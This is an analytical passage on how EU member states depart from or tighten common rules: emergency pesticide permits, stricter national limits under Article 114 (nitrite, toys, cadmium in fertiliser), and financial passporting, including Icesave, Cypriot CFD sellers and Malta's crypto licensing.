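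PAN Europe called these permits a breach of the ruling. That is probably right for neonicotinoid seed coatings. For diquat, a sprayed weedkiller, the claim depends on the broader reading of the judgment, which the court's wording on unapproved substances does not support well.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed approving most active substances with no end date, as part of a package to simplify food and feed law. Fewer substances would then lose approval for lack of renewal, so governments would need fewer emergency permits. The number of permits would fall without any gain in safety, making it a poorer measure of how closely countries keep to the common rule.

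### Disinfectants in the pandemic

A separate law, the Biocidal Products Regulation of 2012, governs disinfectants, preservatives and rat poisons. Under its Article 55, a national authority that has no other way to contain a danger to public health, animal health or the environment may allow, for up to 180 days, a product that does not meet the normal conditions. To extend the permit, the authority must ask the Commission, which can grant up to 550 more days. Under Article 53, by contrast, a state can repeat a pesticide permit on its own unless the Commission acts to stop it.

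In spring 2020, hospitals and shops ran short of hand disinfectant. Germany and other states used Article 55 to let pharmacies and chemical firms make it from isopropyl alcohol, often following a World Health Organization recipe. The EU had already approved the alcohol for this use, so the permits waived the authorisation of each product rather than overriding a ban. The shortage affected everybody at once and ended when factories caught up. The beet permits met none of these conditions. The EU had banned the ingredient as dangerous, and aphids come back every spring.

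### The four signs

Applicants did not cluster in the more permissive states, because growers cannot move their fields. The six states that permitted the most substances also have about half of the EU's farmland.

The evidence on the quality of checks is mixed. EFSA found alternatives for half of the Romanian and Lithuanian uses it examined from 2017, but it accepted all the beet permits of 2020 and 2021. The permits that ran past 120 days broke a limit that was easy to check.

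Many states loosened restrictions at about the same time, and their shared loss of products explains this better than competition does. France's change of law is the one case where competition may have played a part.

The common rule stayed as strict on paper, but for years permits allowed outdoor use in much of the EU despite the ban. The judgment restored the ban for coated seeds. Governments can still renew permits for other unapproved substances, and the Court has not ruled on whether a danger that returns every year is an emergency.

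## Permission to keep stricter national rules

The carve-out in Article 114 of the EU treaty is for states that want to forbid something the EU allows, whereas emergency pesticide permits let a state allow something the EU forbids. A stricter national rule can divide the market or shield local firms from competitors, but it can also give the EU a reason to tighten the common rule.

### Old rules and new rules

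The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* sets out the detailed procedure that grew out of the 1986 opt-out. Under Article 114(4), a state may keep a rule it already had when the EU adopted a common one. It must show the Commission that the rule serves a "major need", such as public health, or protects the environment or the workplace.

Paragraph 5 covers a state that wants to introduce a new rule after the EU has legislated, which is much harder than keeping an existing one. The state needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace, and a problem specific to its territory that arose after the EU adopted the common rule. Public health is not a permitted ground. A state that discovers a new health risk can report it under paragraph 8, and the Commission must then immediately examine whether to propose an EU-wide measure.

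The EU's Court of Justice has explained why new national rules face a harder test than existing ones, in a passage reproduced in *Commission Decision (EU) 2020/1178* (2020). Legislators know which national rules exist when they write a common one, but a later national rule could upset a compromise they have just reached. This reasoning makes sense for trade but is awkward for safety, because evidence about a new product mostly arrives after it is on the market, when the harder test applies.

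The Commission has six months to approve or reject a request, and if it does not answer in time, the state's rule counts as approved. It can take up to six more months if the matter is complex and human health is not in danger. The Amsterdam Treaty, in force since May 1999, introduced this deadline. Before that, Sweden waited about three years for an answer on food colours and sweeteners. Environmental lawyers often call the revised article the "environmental guarantee", as Bär and Albin (2000) do in *The 'Environmental Guarantee' on the Rise*.

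The 1986 opt-out already required the Commission to check a state's motives. The Commission must now also check that the state's rule is not an obstacle to the internal market. Read literally, this condition would block every request, since any stricter rule keeps some lawful products out. The Commission therefore rejects only rules whose effect on trade is out of proportion to their aim, and the burden of proof is on the state.

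Two further paragraphs constrain states. If the Commission or another government thinks a state is misusing the article, it can go to the Court without the usual preliminary steps. Paragraph 10 provides for safeguard clauses in the common laws themselves, like those of the New Approach.

Paragraph 7 matters most for the safety floor. Whenever the Commission approves a stricter national rule, it must immediately examine whether to propose a change to the common rule. It does not have to propose anything, and the treaty sets no deadline for finishing this examination.

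### Denmark's limits on nitrite

Nitrite preserves cured meat and prevents the growth of the bacteria that cause botulism, a rare but often fatal poisoning. It can also form nitrosamines, some of which cause cancer. Denmark allowed less nitrite than EU law did and asked to keep its own limits for nitrites, nitrates and sulphites. The European Commission refused in its *Commission Decision of 26 October 1999* (1999).

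Denmark sued, and in 2003 the Court annulled the refusal for nitrites and nitrates. No state had challenged such a refusal before, according to the European Court of Justice's *The Court annuls the Commission's decision refusing authorisation for Danish provisions* (2003). A state may keep an existing rule because it considers a health risk greater than the EU's legislators did. It does not need new evidence, because that condition belongs to paragraph 5. The Commission had also paid too little attention to its own scientific committee, which had questioned the EU's nitrite limits in 1990 and 1995.

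The judgment also affected the rules for the whole EU. The EU had mainly limited the amount of nitrite left in the finished meat, although the scientists thought the amount producers added mattered more for stopping the bacteria. In 2006 legislators switched to limits on the amount added, and the EU's 2008 decision on the Danish rules lists the Court's ruling among the reasons for the switch. That decision let Denmark keep its lower limits. The EU reduced its own limits in 2023, 24 years after it first refused to allow Denmark's.

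A lower nitrite limit reduces exposure to nitrosamines but slightly raises the risk of botulism, so it is not automatically safer. Denmark's experience was useful because it had applied the lower limits to ordinary food for years, and others could see whether botulism followed.

### Upper Austria's ban on genetically modified crops

In 2003 the region of Upper Austria planned to ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops. The EU had already harmonised the rules on releasing such crops, so Austria had to meet the conditions of paragraph 5. It argued that the region's many small and organic farms would make it very difficult to keep modified and ordinary crops apart.

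EFSA found no new scientific evidence in the Austrian file, and the Commission rejected the request that September. The Commission also found that the problem was not specific to Upper Austria, because small farms exist in every member state. The Court upheld the refusal in 2007.

Several governments kept restricting these crops by other legal means. In 2015 the EU gave way and adopted a directive that lets each state ban cultivation on its own territory, for reasons such as land use or farm policy. By the end of that year, 17 governments had used it, including Austria's. The dispute therefore widened the carve-out rather than tightening the common rule, and Austria got its way 12 years after the refusal without proving that the crops were dangerous.

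### Germany's limits for toys

A 2009 EU toy directive changed the limits for several toxic substances, and Germany asked to keep the old ones, claiming that they protected children better. Whether they did depends on the material, as the table shows for three substances. It gives the maximum amount of each substance, in milligrams per kilogram of toy material, that may escape from the toy in laboratory tests.

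| Substance | Old limit | New limit, dry or powdery material | New limit, liquid or sticky material | New limit, scraped-off material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic | 25 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 47 |
| Antimony | 60 | 45 | 11.3 | 560 |
| Mercury | 60 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 94 |

The new limits assume that a child may swallow 100 mg a day of dry material such as chalk, 400 mg of liquid material such as finger paint, or 8 mg scraped from a hard surface. Each of the three new limits for arsenic permits slightly under 0.4 micrograms a day. The old limit permits 2.5 micrograms from chalk and 10 from finger paint, but only 0.2 from a hard surface. Germany's limit was therefore stricter for wooden blocks and plastic cars, but much looser for materials such as chalk and finger paint, which children swallow in larger amounts.

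The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 March 2012* (2012) rejected the German limits for these three substances. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, agreed that Germany had not proved that its limits gave better protection (European Court of Justice, 2014). Germany appealed and lost, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court, in line with the General Court, confirms the Commission's ban* (2015).

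Germany won its case on lead. The Commission had approved its limit only until 21 July 2013 at the latest, and the new limits took effect on 20 July, so the approval ran out just as Germany began to need it. Sanchez-Graells's *When time limits result in a prohibition* discusses the General Court's ruling that the Commission cannot present a refusal as a temporary authorisation.

The EU soon tightened its common limits on the two substances for which Germany had received temporary approval. It cut the barium limits by two thirds in July 2013 and the lead limits by about 85% in 2017. Germany's complaint had drawn attention to both substances, but new toxicological assessments also supported the cuts.

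### How many requests succeeded

Few states use the procedure. Udenrigsministeriet's *Svar på Folketingets Europaudvalgs spørgsmål ad L 53 af 8. april 2008* (2008), an answer from Denmark's foreign ministry to the Danish parliament, lists 31 decisions between 1994 and 2006. Three of them only extended the deadline. Of the other 28, the Commission approved 16, rejected ten and declined to examine two.

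The 16 approvals, a success rate of 57%, covered only four substances. Six were for cadmium in fertilisers, six for the wood preservative creosote, three for pentachlorophenol (PCP), also a wood preservative, and one for short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals. The Netherlands, Sweden, Austria, Denmark, Finland and Germany were the only states to receive approvals. Several approvals were renewals or second rounds of the same dispute. Requests on medicines, food additives, azo dyes and diesel exhaust all failed.

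Later cases are similarly rare. Denmark's environment and food ministry, Miljø- og Fødevareministeriet (2017), counted two requests in its field since 1999, both about industrial greenhouse gases and both successful. The European Commission's *Notification pursuant to Article 114, paragraph 4* (2024) shows that states still use the procedure. By comparison, the Commission's *The operation of the Single Market Transparency Directive from 2016 to 2020* (2022) reports that states notified 3,553 draft technical rules in that period under a separate directive. That procedure covers goods where states are still free to make rules, so the figure gives only a sense of scale.

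*Differentiated Integration or Uniform Regime* (2017) suggests that the number is low because the permitted grounds are narrow and the Commission and the courts interpret them rigidly. The other states were not necessarily content with the common rules. Some may have got what they wanted during the negotiations, where a government can point out that it would otherwise request an opt-out.

The count also omits some stricter rules because countries kept them without asking for approval. Denmark had limited cadmium in fertiliser since 1989 and had applied the limit to harmonised fertilisers too, but it did not ask for approval under Article 114 until January 2020.

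### The safeguard clause in chemicals law

Article 129 of REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, lets a state provisionally restrict a chemical if it has good grounds to believe that people or the environment need immediate protection. The state must inform the Commission, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and the other states without delay. The Commission then has 60 days to authorise the measure for a set period or order the state to withdraw it. If the Commission authorises a restriction, the state must propose an EU-wide one within three months.

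France used the clause in 2013. Manufacturers of cellulose wadding, a home insulation made mostly of shredded paper, had begun to add ammonium salts to make it less flammable. In damp conditions the salts can release ammonia, an irritant gas. About forty people reported symptoms typical of exposure, according to ANSES, France's health and safety agency.

The French government banned wadding with these salts on 21 June 2013 and informed the Commission on 14 August (European Commission, 2013). The Commission authorised the ban two months later, for three years. ANSES wrote the proposal for an EU restriction, and in June 2014 ECHA opened a six-month public consultation on it.

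The proposal became EU law on 23 June 2016, almost exactly three years after the French ban, which the regulation cites as its starting point. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1017* (2016), wadding with ammonium salts may now be sold only if it produces less than 3 parts per million of ammonia in a standard test. The limit took effect in July 2018, except in states with an authorised provisional measure, where it applied from July 2016.

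The common rule was somewhat looser than France's. It replaced a ban with an emission limit, so a manufacturer that found a way to keep the ammonia from escaping could return to the French market. For the other states, most of which had had no rule, it was much stricter than before.

Article 129 worked quickly partly because it requires the state that wants the restriction to do the paperwork and sets deadlines for both sides. Article 114(7), by contrast, leaves the next step to the Commission. The case was also easy because the patients were identifiable, the industry was small and the remedy was obvious.

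### Joining in 1995 with stricter rules

Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the EU in January 1995 with some environmental rules stricter than the EU's. Their governments had promised voters that membership would not lower these standards. Under the accession treaty, the three could keep certain rules for four years while the EU reviewed its own. The review did not guarantee that the EU would raise its standards to match.

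The EU tightened its own rules in some cases. The treaty listed the EU's rules on mercury in batteries for review, and in 1998 the Commission banned almost all mercury from ordinary batteries. The EU took much longer to act on cadmium.

Cadmium is a toxic metal that occurs naturally in the phosphate rock used to make fertiliser. Crops absorb it from the soil, and it stays in the human body for decades and damages the kidneys. All three newcomers limited it in fertiliser, but the EU did not. When the four years ended without a common limit, the EU extended the exception to the end of 2001, according to a European Commission decision on Finland's rule. The Commission then approved all three national limits under Article 114's predecessor in 2002, and again in 2006.

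The EU agreed on its first common limit in November 2018. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1009* set it at 60 mg of cadmium per kilogram of phosphate from July 2022, 27 years after the three states joined. The table compares it with some of the national limits, which several states express per kilogram of phosphorus. One kilogram of phosphate contains about 0.44 kg of phosphorus, so Sweden's limit of 100 mg per kilogram of phosphorus is about 44 mg per kilogram of phosphate.

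| Limit | Cadmium per kg of phosphate (mg) |
|---|---|
| Austria | 75 |
| EU, since July 2022 | 60 |
| Denmark | 48 |
| Sweden | 44 |
| Finland | 22 |
| Hungary and Slovakia | 20 |

Some of these figures come from the trade magazine World Fertilizer's *PhosAgro welcomes EU-wide cap on cadmium levels in fertilizers* (2019). The EU's common cadmium limit is stricter than Austria's but considerably weaker than Sweden's and Finland's. States with an approved national limit may keep it until the EU limit is at least as strict.

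The 60 mg cadmium limit raised the floor only slightly, since about 91% of fertilisers in Europe already met it in 2014. In 2002 the EU's scientific advisers had concluded that cadmium would keep accumulating in most European soils at 40 mg or more, and that 20 mg or less should prevent this over a century. The Commission therefore proposed lowering the limit from 60 to 20 mg over 12 years. Legislators adopted only the first step and asked the Commission to review the limit by July 2026. In 2020 the Commission thought 60 mg was unlikely to reduce the build-up significantly.

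The limit also does not cover fertilisers sold under national rules, according to Agence Europe's *EU sets maximum cadmium content of phosphate fertilisers at 60 mg/kg*. Makers can choose between these rules, which apply to products sold in one state, and the CE marking, which opens the whole EU market. Just before the reform, the EU's rules left out nearly half of the fertilisers on the market, according to the European Parliament's *Fertilisers/cadmium*.

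In 2011 Sweden asked to cut its limit further, to the equivalent of 20 mg, the level that the scientists had considered sufficient. Because this was a new rule, it fell under paragraph 5, and the European Commission refused the request in its *Commission Decision of 17 October 2012* (2012). Sweden could keep a rule from before 1995 but could not update it to match later science, which seems perverse if the aim is to protect soil and food.

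### How often the common rule rose

In most of the disputes that ended in approval, the EU eventually tightened its own rule. The times in the table run from the accession treaty, the French ban or the Commission's first decision on the national rule.

| Subject | National step | Stricter common rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creosote | Approvals for four states, 1999 | 2001 | 2 |
| Ammonium salts | French ban, 2013 | 2016 | 3 |
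| PCP | First approval for Germany, 1992 | 1999 | 7 |
| Nitrite levels in meat | Refusal for Denmark, 1999 | 2023 | 24 |
| Cadmium in fertiliser | Accession treaty, 1995 | 2019 | 24 |

These cases support the claim in *Differentiated Integration or Uniform Regime* that such carve-outs help the EU learn and may eventually make rules more uniform. But only the ammonium case shows the cause clearly, because France's national measure obliged France to propose an EU-wide one. In the others, the same growing evidence of harm could have led to both the national rule and the EU's later change. The common rule can evidently become stricter even when the EU has not approved a stricter national one. In 2002 the EU restricted organotin compounds, which shipowners used in paint to keep barnacles off hulls, after refusing stricter national rules on them for Belgium in 2000 and Germany in 2001.

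The national rules probably had more influence on how strict the common rule was where they had run for years without trouble. In 2020, Denmark reported that its farmers had never had difficulty finding fertiliser that met its limit. This practical evidence, which no risk assessment could have supplied, answers the usual objection that a stricter limit would cause shortages.

### Protectionism and divided markets

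A government can use a safety rule to keep out foreign competitors, so the Commission must check every request for this. Denmark's cadmium limit passed this check easily because the country has no phosphate mines to protect, the limit applied equally to Danish and foreign sellers, and fertiliser imports from other member states had grown since 1988.

However, the test depends heavily on others objecting. The Commission found no disguised restriction "in the absence of any evidence" of one. It had published a notice, which nobody answered, and asked the other governments, none of which opposed the request. Competitors may not bother to object over a market as small as Denmark's, which accounts for 2 to 3% of European fertiliser sales. A similar rule in Germany or France would probably meet more resistance.

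Strict cadmium limits also help producers whose phosphate rock contains little of the metal. PhosAgro, a Russian company with such rock, welcomed the EU limit as a "historic decision". Rivals that mine rock with more cadmium, notably in North Africa, would have to remove it or sell elsewhere. The rule can be justified on health grounds and still benefit PhosAgro, much as the Californian carmakers in Vogel's example gained when other states copied the standard they already met.

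Manufacturers mainly complain that rules differ between countries. After the toy judgment, *General Court of the European Union* (2014), a comment by Noerr, a law firm that advises companies on product liability, reported that many in the industry were surprised that the German government would create such obstacles. A toymaker that sells in 27 states has to test for the strictest limit or make a separate version. The German case gives the complaint some weight, because the separate limits would have added these costs without clearly making children safer.

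For fertiliser, the costs look modest but not zero, since Finland has sought to relax its cadmium limit temporarily to lower prices and widen supply during a market shortage. Such a relaxation also shows that a state that goes above the floor can return to it without asking permission.

### The four signs

Firms have no reason to seek out a stricter state, so stricter national rules do not lead to regulatory shopping. Requests to keep such rules come mostly from a few wealthy northern states, which suggests that the procedure mainly serves governments with their own scientific agencies and a public that cares about the subject.

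The Commission examined requests closely enough to find the weakness in Germany's toy limits, but it was much worse at noticing states that never asked for permission. Denmark, for example, kept cadmium limits without approval for three decades.

No state loosened its rules in response. By 2019, 21 EU countries had some limit on cadmium in fertiliser. They may have imitated the early movers, or they may have reacted to the same evidence.

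The common rule became stricter in most cases, though sometimes only after more than twenty years, and it usually remained weaker than the rules of the strictest states. The limits for cadmium and ammonia raised the floor in states that had no rule of their own.

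## One licence for the whole market: financial passporting

A state that keeps a stricter rule under Article 114 changes only what firms may sell on its own territory. In finance, one state's decision usually affects the whole EU, because a bank, investment fund or crypto exchange licensed by one national authority can do business in every member state. This is called passporting and, like type-approval for cars, it is not a carve-out. Anyone who buys a car can measure its exhaust, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a financial firm is solvent or keeps its clients' money safe, so the authority that licensed it must keep checking for as long as the firm operates.

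### How a passport works

The newest passport comes from the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied in full since 30 December 2024 and covers firms that trade or store crypto-assets for clients. A firm applies to the authority of the state where it has its registered office (the home authority), which checks its managers, finances and computer systems. Once licensed, the firm tells the home authority which other states it wants clients in. The home authority has ten working days to pass this on to its counterparts there, and the firm waits at most 15 days after giving notice before it can start there.

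Those other states, called host states, must let the firm in and cannot demand a licence of their own. If a host authority has clear grounds to suspect wrongdoing, it must first tell the home authority. It may act itself only if the home authority's response fails, and only after informing the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU body that coordinates national market regulators. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *MICA CASP authorisations*, points out that this makes each national authority a gatekeeper for the whole market.

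The crypto passport became more important on 1 July 2026, when the transitional period for existing firms ended. States had been able to let firms that already operated under national law continue without the new licence for up to 18 months. Any firm that still serves EU clients without a licence is now breaking EU law, according to ESMA's *Statement on the End of Transitional Periods under MiCA* (2026).

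### What passporting achieved

Investment funds are the strongest example in favour of passporting. Under a 1985 directive, a fund that one member state approves for sale to ordinary savers can be sold in all the others. A Portuguese saver can buy a fund that a German firm manages from Luxembourg, without the fund needing approval from each of the 27 states. Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 inhabitants, now hosts funds worth more than €5 trillion, and Ireland hosts more than €4 trillion.

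Few markets are more concentrated in small states, yet this concentration has led to few large losses for savers. A serious exception was LuxAlpha, a Luxembourg fund that had about $1.4 billion invested with the American fraudster Bernard Madoff when his scheme collapsed in December 2008. French ministers blamed Luxembourg for demanding too little of the bank that was supposed to look after the fund's assets, and the EU later tightened the duties of such banks in every member state.

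The design of the rules probably explains part of the good record. They limit what a fund may own and require a separate institution to hold its assets, so savers do not lose their money if the manager goes bankrupt. In the three failures below, clients depended much more on the firm itself, and therefore on its supervisor.

### Icesave

In October 2006 Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three big banks, began taking savings from the British public through an online account called Icesave, which it extended to the Netherlands in May 2008. Iceland is not in the EU but applies its single-market rules. Icesave was legally a branch of Landsbanki, not a separate company, so Iceland's regulator supervised the bank's solvency, and Iceland's guarantee scheme owed each saver up to €20,887 if the bank failed.

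Icesave paid high interest and grew fast. When Landsbanki collapsed on 7 October 2008, more than 300,000 British savers had about £4.5 billion in Icesave, and some 120,000 Dutch savers had about €1.7 billion. Together they outnumbered Iceland's population. British regulators had pressed Landsbanki that year to move the accounts into a British subsidiary, but it had not done so. Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank that failed the same week, took British savings through a subsidiary with a British licence, and the British authorities transferred those accounts to another bank almost at once.

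The British and Dutch governments repaid Icesave's savers and asked Iceland to refund nearly €4 billion, about €12,000 per inhabitant. Icelanders rejected the repayment terms in two referendums. In January 2013 the EFTA Court, which rules on single-market law for Iceland, held that the state had not broken that law. The law required Iceland to set up a guarantee scheme, but not to pay from public money when a crisis brought down most of its banks. Landsbanki's remaining assets covered the sums the two governments had claimed, with the last payment made in 2016.

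There is little sign that Iceland's authority was lenient in order to attract business. It had a few dozen staff, while the banks' assets had grown to about ten times the country's annual output, so even a willing supervisor would have struggled. Adair Turner, the head of Britain's financial regulator, concluded in his 2009 review of the crisis that Europe needed either more powers for host states or more supervision at European level. The EU raised the deposit guarantee to €100,000 per saver but left each state to run its own scheme.

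### Cyprus and the retail betting firms

A contract for difference (CFD) is a bet on the price of a currency, share or other asset that the client never owns. The client deposits a small part of the sum at stake. Some firms offered leverage of 500 to 1, at which a 0.2% price move against the client wipes out the deposit. A binary option pays a fixed amount if a price is above a certain level at a set time, and nothing otherwise. The seller often takes the other side of the bet, so it gains when its client loses.

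Cyprus classified binary options as financial instruments in 2012, so sellers could get a Cypriot licence and a passport. The island became the main EU base for online sellers of both products, who reached clients in larger countries by phone and internet.

France's financial markets authority, the AMF, found in 2014 that 89% of French retail clients who traded CFDs and currencies had lost money over four years, on average nearly €11,000 each. ESMA collected national studies in 2018 and found that 74 to 89% of retail CFD accounts lost money, with average losses per client of €1,600 to €29,000. These figures cover sellers from several countries, so they are better evidence about the product than about Cypriot supervision.

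Penalties imposed by the home regulator offer a little more evidence about its supervision. In January 2016 Banc de Binary, a Cyprus-licensed seller of binary options, settled with the Cypriot authority for €350,000. Weeks later it agreed to pay about $11 million in the United States for selling to Americans without registration. The offences differed, but the gap resembles the one between European and American penalties for Volkswagen.

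Host states could not withdraw a Cypriot licence, so they acted against the product or its marketing. Belgium banned firms from selling binary options and CFDs to retail clients in 2016, France banned electronic advertising for the riskiest products, and Germany restricted CFDs that could leave a client owing more than the deposit. ESMA then used a power it had gained in January 2018 to ban the sale of binary options to retail clients from July and limit CFDs from August. Leverage could not exceed 30 to 1 on major currencies and 2 to 1 on crypto-assets, clients could not lose more than they had paid in, and each firm had to state what share of its retail accounts lost money.

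ESMA renewed its measures every three months until national rules replaced them in 2019. The measures raised the floor in every state, including Cyprus, several years after the losses were known. They also left gaps, and some firms encouraged clients to register as professionals, who had less protection, or to open accounts with sister companies outside Europe. In 2022, an ESMA peer review of six authorities found that home authorities still needed to significantly improve how they licensed and supervised firms with clients abroad.

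### Malta's crypto licences

Malta's financial regulator appears to have been selective about crypto firms. The government decided in 2017 to make crypto a new pillar of the economy. Christopher Buttigieg, head of supervision at the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), told BusinessNow.mt that the authority persuaded the government to regulate the sector first. Malta had its own law by 2018, and firms had to qualify under it or leave. Of more than 180 registered companies, only 13 obtained a licence. The MFSA's staff grew from 230 in 2018 to 550 by 2025.

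MiCA made Malta's licensing decisions matter more, because a Maltese licence now gave access to the whole EU market. Malta has about an eighth of 1% of the EU's population. By the arithmetic of the worked example, a state that small would approve a product with an expected harm of up to about 8,000, compared with 220 for a state with 5% of the population, because its own residents would bear so little of the harm.

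In April 2025 ESMA's board, which consists mainly of the heads of national authorities, ordered a fast review of how the MFSA had licensed one crypto firm, which ESMA did not name. The reviewers came from ESMA, the European Banking Authority and national authorities. They published their findings in July 2025:

| Area | Rating |
|---|---|
| Staff and other resources | fully meets expectations |
| Supervision and use of powers | largely meets expectations |
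| Licensing | only partially meets expectations |

The MFSA had granted the licence while material issues were still open with the firm's business plan, possible conflicts of interest, governance, computer systems and controls against money laundering. These areas make up much of what a licence is supposed to certify. The reviewers thought the process should have been longer and more thorough, and could not see why the MFSA had not made the firm fix its main deficiencies before licensing it, as Agence Europe reported in *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*. An authority has the most influence over a firm before it grants the licence, because the firm still wants something only the authority can give.

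The MFSA (2025) welcomed the review and stressed the better grades, saying it was "largely meeting expectations" overall. It said seven years of experience with crypto firms had let it process applications efficiently. It also reported over 200 inspections, 134 enforcement actions and €926,485 in penalties in 2024. These figures don't separate crypto firms from the rest of its work. Buttigieg said the authority would carry out all the recommendations by the end of September 2025 and have its internal auditors confirm this.

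The reply is partly convincing. The reviewers praised the MFSA's expertise and its recruitment of crypto specialists, and they found its supervision after certain later events largely appropriate. They examined only one licence and did not review any other authority in the same way, so nobody knows whether regulators in Paris or Frankfurt would have done better. ESMA gave its licensing advice to all national authorities, which suggests it did not think the weaknesses were unique to Malta. According to Hogan Lovells, the advice included testing a firm's plans against its expected growth and checking whether the firm could block malicious transactions after a hack.

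But Malta's officials also say they aim to attract firms. Buttigieg said that the changes would make Malta stronger "both in attracting companies and in carrying out day-to-day supervision", and the MFSA's chief executive hoped the review would reassure firms considering a Maltese licence. Attracting firms need not conflict with careful supervision, because a careful regulator attracts firms that want a good reputation. With this firm, though, the MFSA fell short at the stage where speed helps an applicant most.

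### The demand for one supervisor

In September 2025 France's AMF and its Austrian and Italian counterparts, the FMA and Consob, called for ESMA to license, supervise and punish the largest crypto firms itself. Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, the AMF's president, told Reuters that platforms were shopping around Europe for "a weak link" (*France aims to restrict crypto license 'passporting' in EU regulatory showdown*, 2025). She did not rule out refusing a passport from another state, but compared doing so to an "atomic weapon" because it would be legally difficult and bad for the single market. She gave no examples of firms that had shopped around. Reuters noted that Coinbase had obtained its licence in Luxembourg and Gemini in Malta, but this alone does not show why the two large American exchanges chose those countries.

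In *European Crypto-Asset Markets' Framework*, AMF, FMA and Consob accept that serving Europe from one state is legitimate. But they estimate that ten platforms handle 90% of crypto trading, so a mistake by one home authority can affect clients throughout Europe. This argument does not depend on proof of regulatory shopping. After several months of MiCA, the three authorities also thought that coordination between national authorities had reached its limits.

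Two of their other complaints are about the common rule itself, so a central supervisor alone would not resolve them. Some large platforms have only a broker in the EU. The broker passes clients' orders to an exchange outside the EU, where European authorities cannot easily see the trades. The Commission also interpreted MiCA as not letting authorities require a cybersecurity certificate before granting a licence. A French law of 2019 had allowed the AMF to demand a security audit, so France appears to have lost a stricter check under the common rule.

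France has a stake in this. It has long wanted more powers for ESMA, which is based in Paris, and its financial centre competes with those of Luxembourg and Malta. The European Central Bank (ECB) has less of a stake in where crypto firms settle, and in November 2026 it also supported moving these powers to ESMA, according to CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026).

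The Commission went further than the three authorities had asked. On 4 December 2025 it proposed that ESMA supervise every crypto firm, along with the most important stock exchanges, clearing houses (which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers) and securities depositories (which hold shares and bonds). A board of independent members would make the decisions, instead of the national authorities that run ESMA now.

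### Who objects, and why

The Council of the EU's *Presidency Steering Note on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026) sets out several objections that governments raised that spring. They thought it disproportionate for a European body to supervise small crypto firms with only local clients. They also feared losing national expertise and closeness to the market. For clearing houses and depositories, they objected that supervision would move to the EU while national taxpayers would still pay for any rescue. Icesave gives that last objection some weight, since the trouble there came partly from separating the authority that supervised a bank from the governments that ended up paying. The objection applies less to crypto firms, whose clients have no public guarantee.

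Fees from supervised firms would rise from about 35% to 65% of ESMA's budget, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress Report on the Market Integration and Supervision Package (MISP)* (2026). Governments also asked the Council's lawyers whether some of ESMA's proposed new powers were compatible with the EU treaties, because a 1958 judgment limits the discretion that EU institutions may hand to other bodies.

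Some objections closely follow national interests. Malta's authority argued in 2025 that centralising so soon would only add a layer of bureaucracy. According to sources cited in *Council plans take Aquis, BME out of Esma oversight* (Thiruchelvam, 2026), Germany, which has no small-state licensing business to defend, pushed to exempt its stock exchange operator, Deutsche Börse, and the resulting criteria would also exempt three others. Luxembourg's finance minister accepted the ministers' October compromise, according to *Kapitalmarktunion* (Tageblatt, 2026).

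Under the 9 October 2026 compromise, only the most significant crypto firms with cross-border business would move to ESMA supervision straight away (The Brussels Times, *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*, 2026). The main positions on crypto firms differ as follows.

| Who | Which crypto firms ESMA would supervise |
|---|---|
| French, Austrian and Italian authorities, September 2025 | significant firms, and others case by case |
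| Commission, December 2025 | all firms |
| Council, October 2026 | the most significant cross-border firms at first |
| Markus Ferber, lead negotiator in Parliament, 2026 | significant firms, with market abuse in crypto trading also under ESMA |

PwC Legal's *MISP moves into political negotiation* describes Ferber's position. Parliament's economic committee adopted its position on 7 December and went further than the Council on other firms: it would put all clearing houses and depositories under ESMA, according to Paperjam's *Le Parlement européen veut élargir les pouvoirs de l'Esma*. EU leaders wanted a final agreement by the end of 2026, but the committee voted so late that this now looks very unlikely. National authorities still license every crypto firm in the EU.

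### What happened when bank supervision moved

The three authorities cite bank supervision as a model. Since November 2014 the ECB has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area. There are now more than a hundred of these, and they hold over 80% of the sector's assets. Teams of ECB and national staff do the daily work. National authorities still supervise smaller banks, but the ECB grants and withdraws licences for all banks.

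Before taking over supervision from national authorities, the ECB examined the books of 130 banks. It found that the banks had overvalued their assets by €48 billion and should have classed another €136 billion of loans and similar assets as non-performing. Part of the €136 billion arose because the ECB applied a single definition of "non-performing" where states had used different ones. Even so, 25 banks had less capital than the test required. The diesel retests gave the same kind of evidence for cars.

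In the working paper *Supranational Supervision*, the economists Haselmann, Singla and Vig used German loan data to compare how much capital different banks had to hold against loans to the same company. Banks that moved to ECB supervision had to hold more than banks that stayed with the national supervisor, and the favourable treatment that larger banks had received disappeared. But the banks' risk estimates became less informative, perhaps because a distant supervisor knows less about local conditions. Some of the riskiest lending also shifted to smaller banks that stayed under national supervision.

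American evidence points the same way. Many US banks have a state licence, and state and federal examiners take turns inspecting them on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that the two gave the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often, and banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones. The paper linked the difference mainly to state examiners' concern for the local economy and partly to their resources. It found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in the industry.

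Both kinds of examiner assessed each bank under the same rules, so this is one of the cleanest tests of local leniency available. The evidence fits Germany's treatment of Volkswagen better than a race between regulators.

Lending moved to smaller banks, and risky crypto business may similarly grow just below the threshold if ESMA supervises only the largest firms. Home authorities would still decide for the whole market there. Malta's Pilatus Bank, for example, was too small for direct ECB supervision, and in 2018 the European Banking Authority found that Malta's anti-money-laundering unit had broken EU law in supervising it. The ECB withdrew the bank's licence later that year, which it could do because it controls the licences of small banks as well as large ones. The Council's compromise would not give ESMA that power over the crypto firms left to national authorities.

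### The four signs

Firms clustered more in finance than in vehicles or chemicals. Cyprus drew firms that sold contracts for difference (CFDs) and binary options but had few other ties to the island. Funds gathered in Luxembourg and Ireland. The fund market shows that a cluster can form around expertise and tax rules without much harm to clients.

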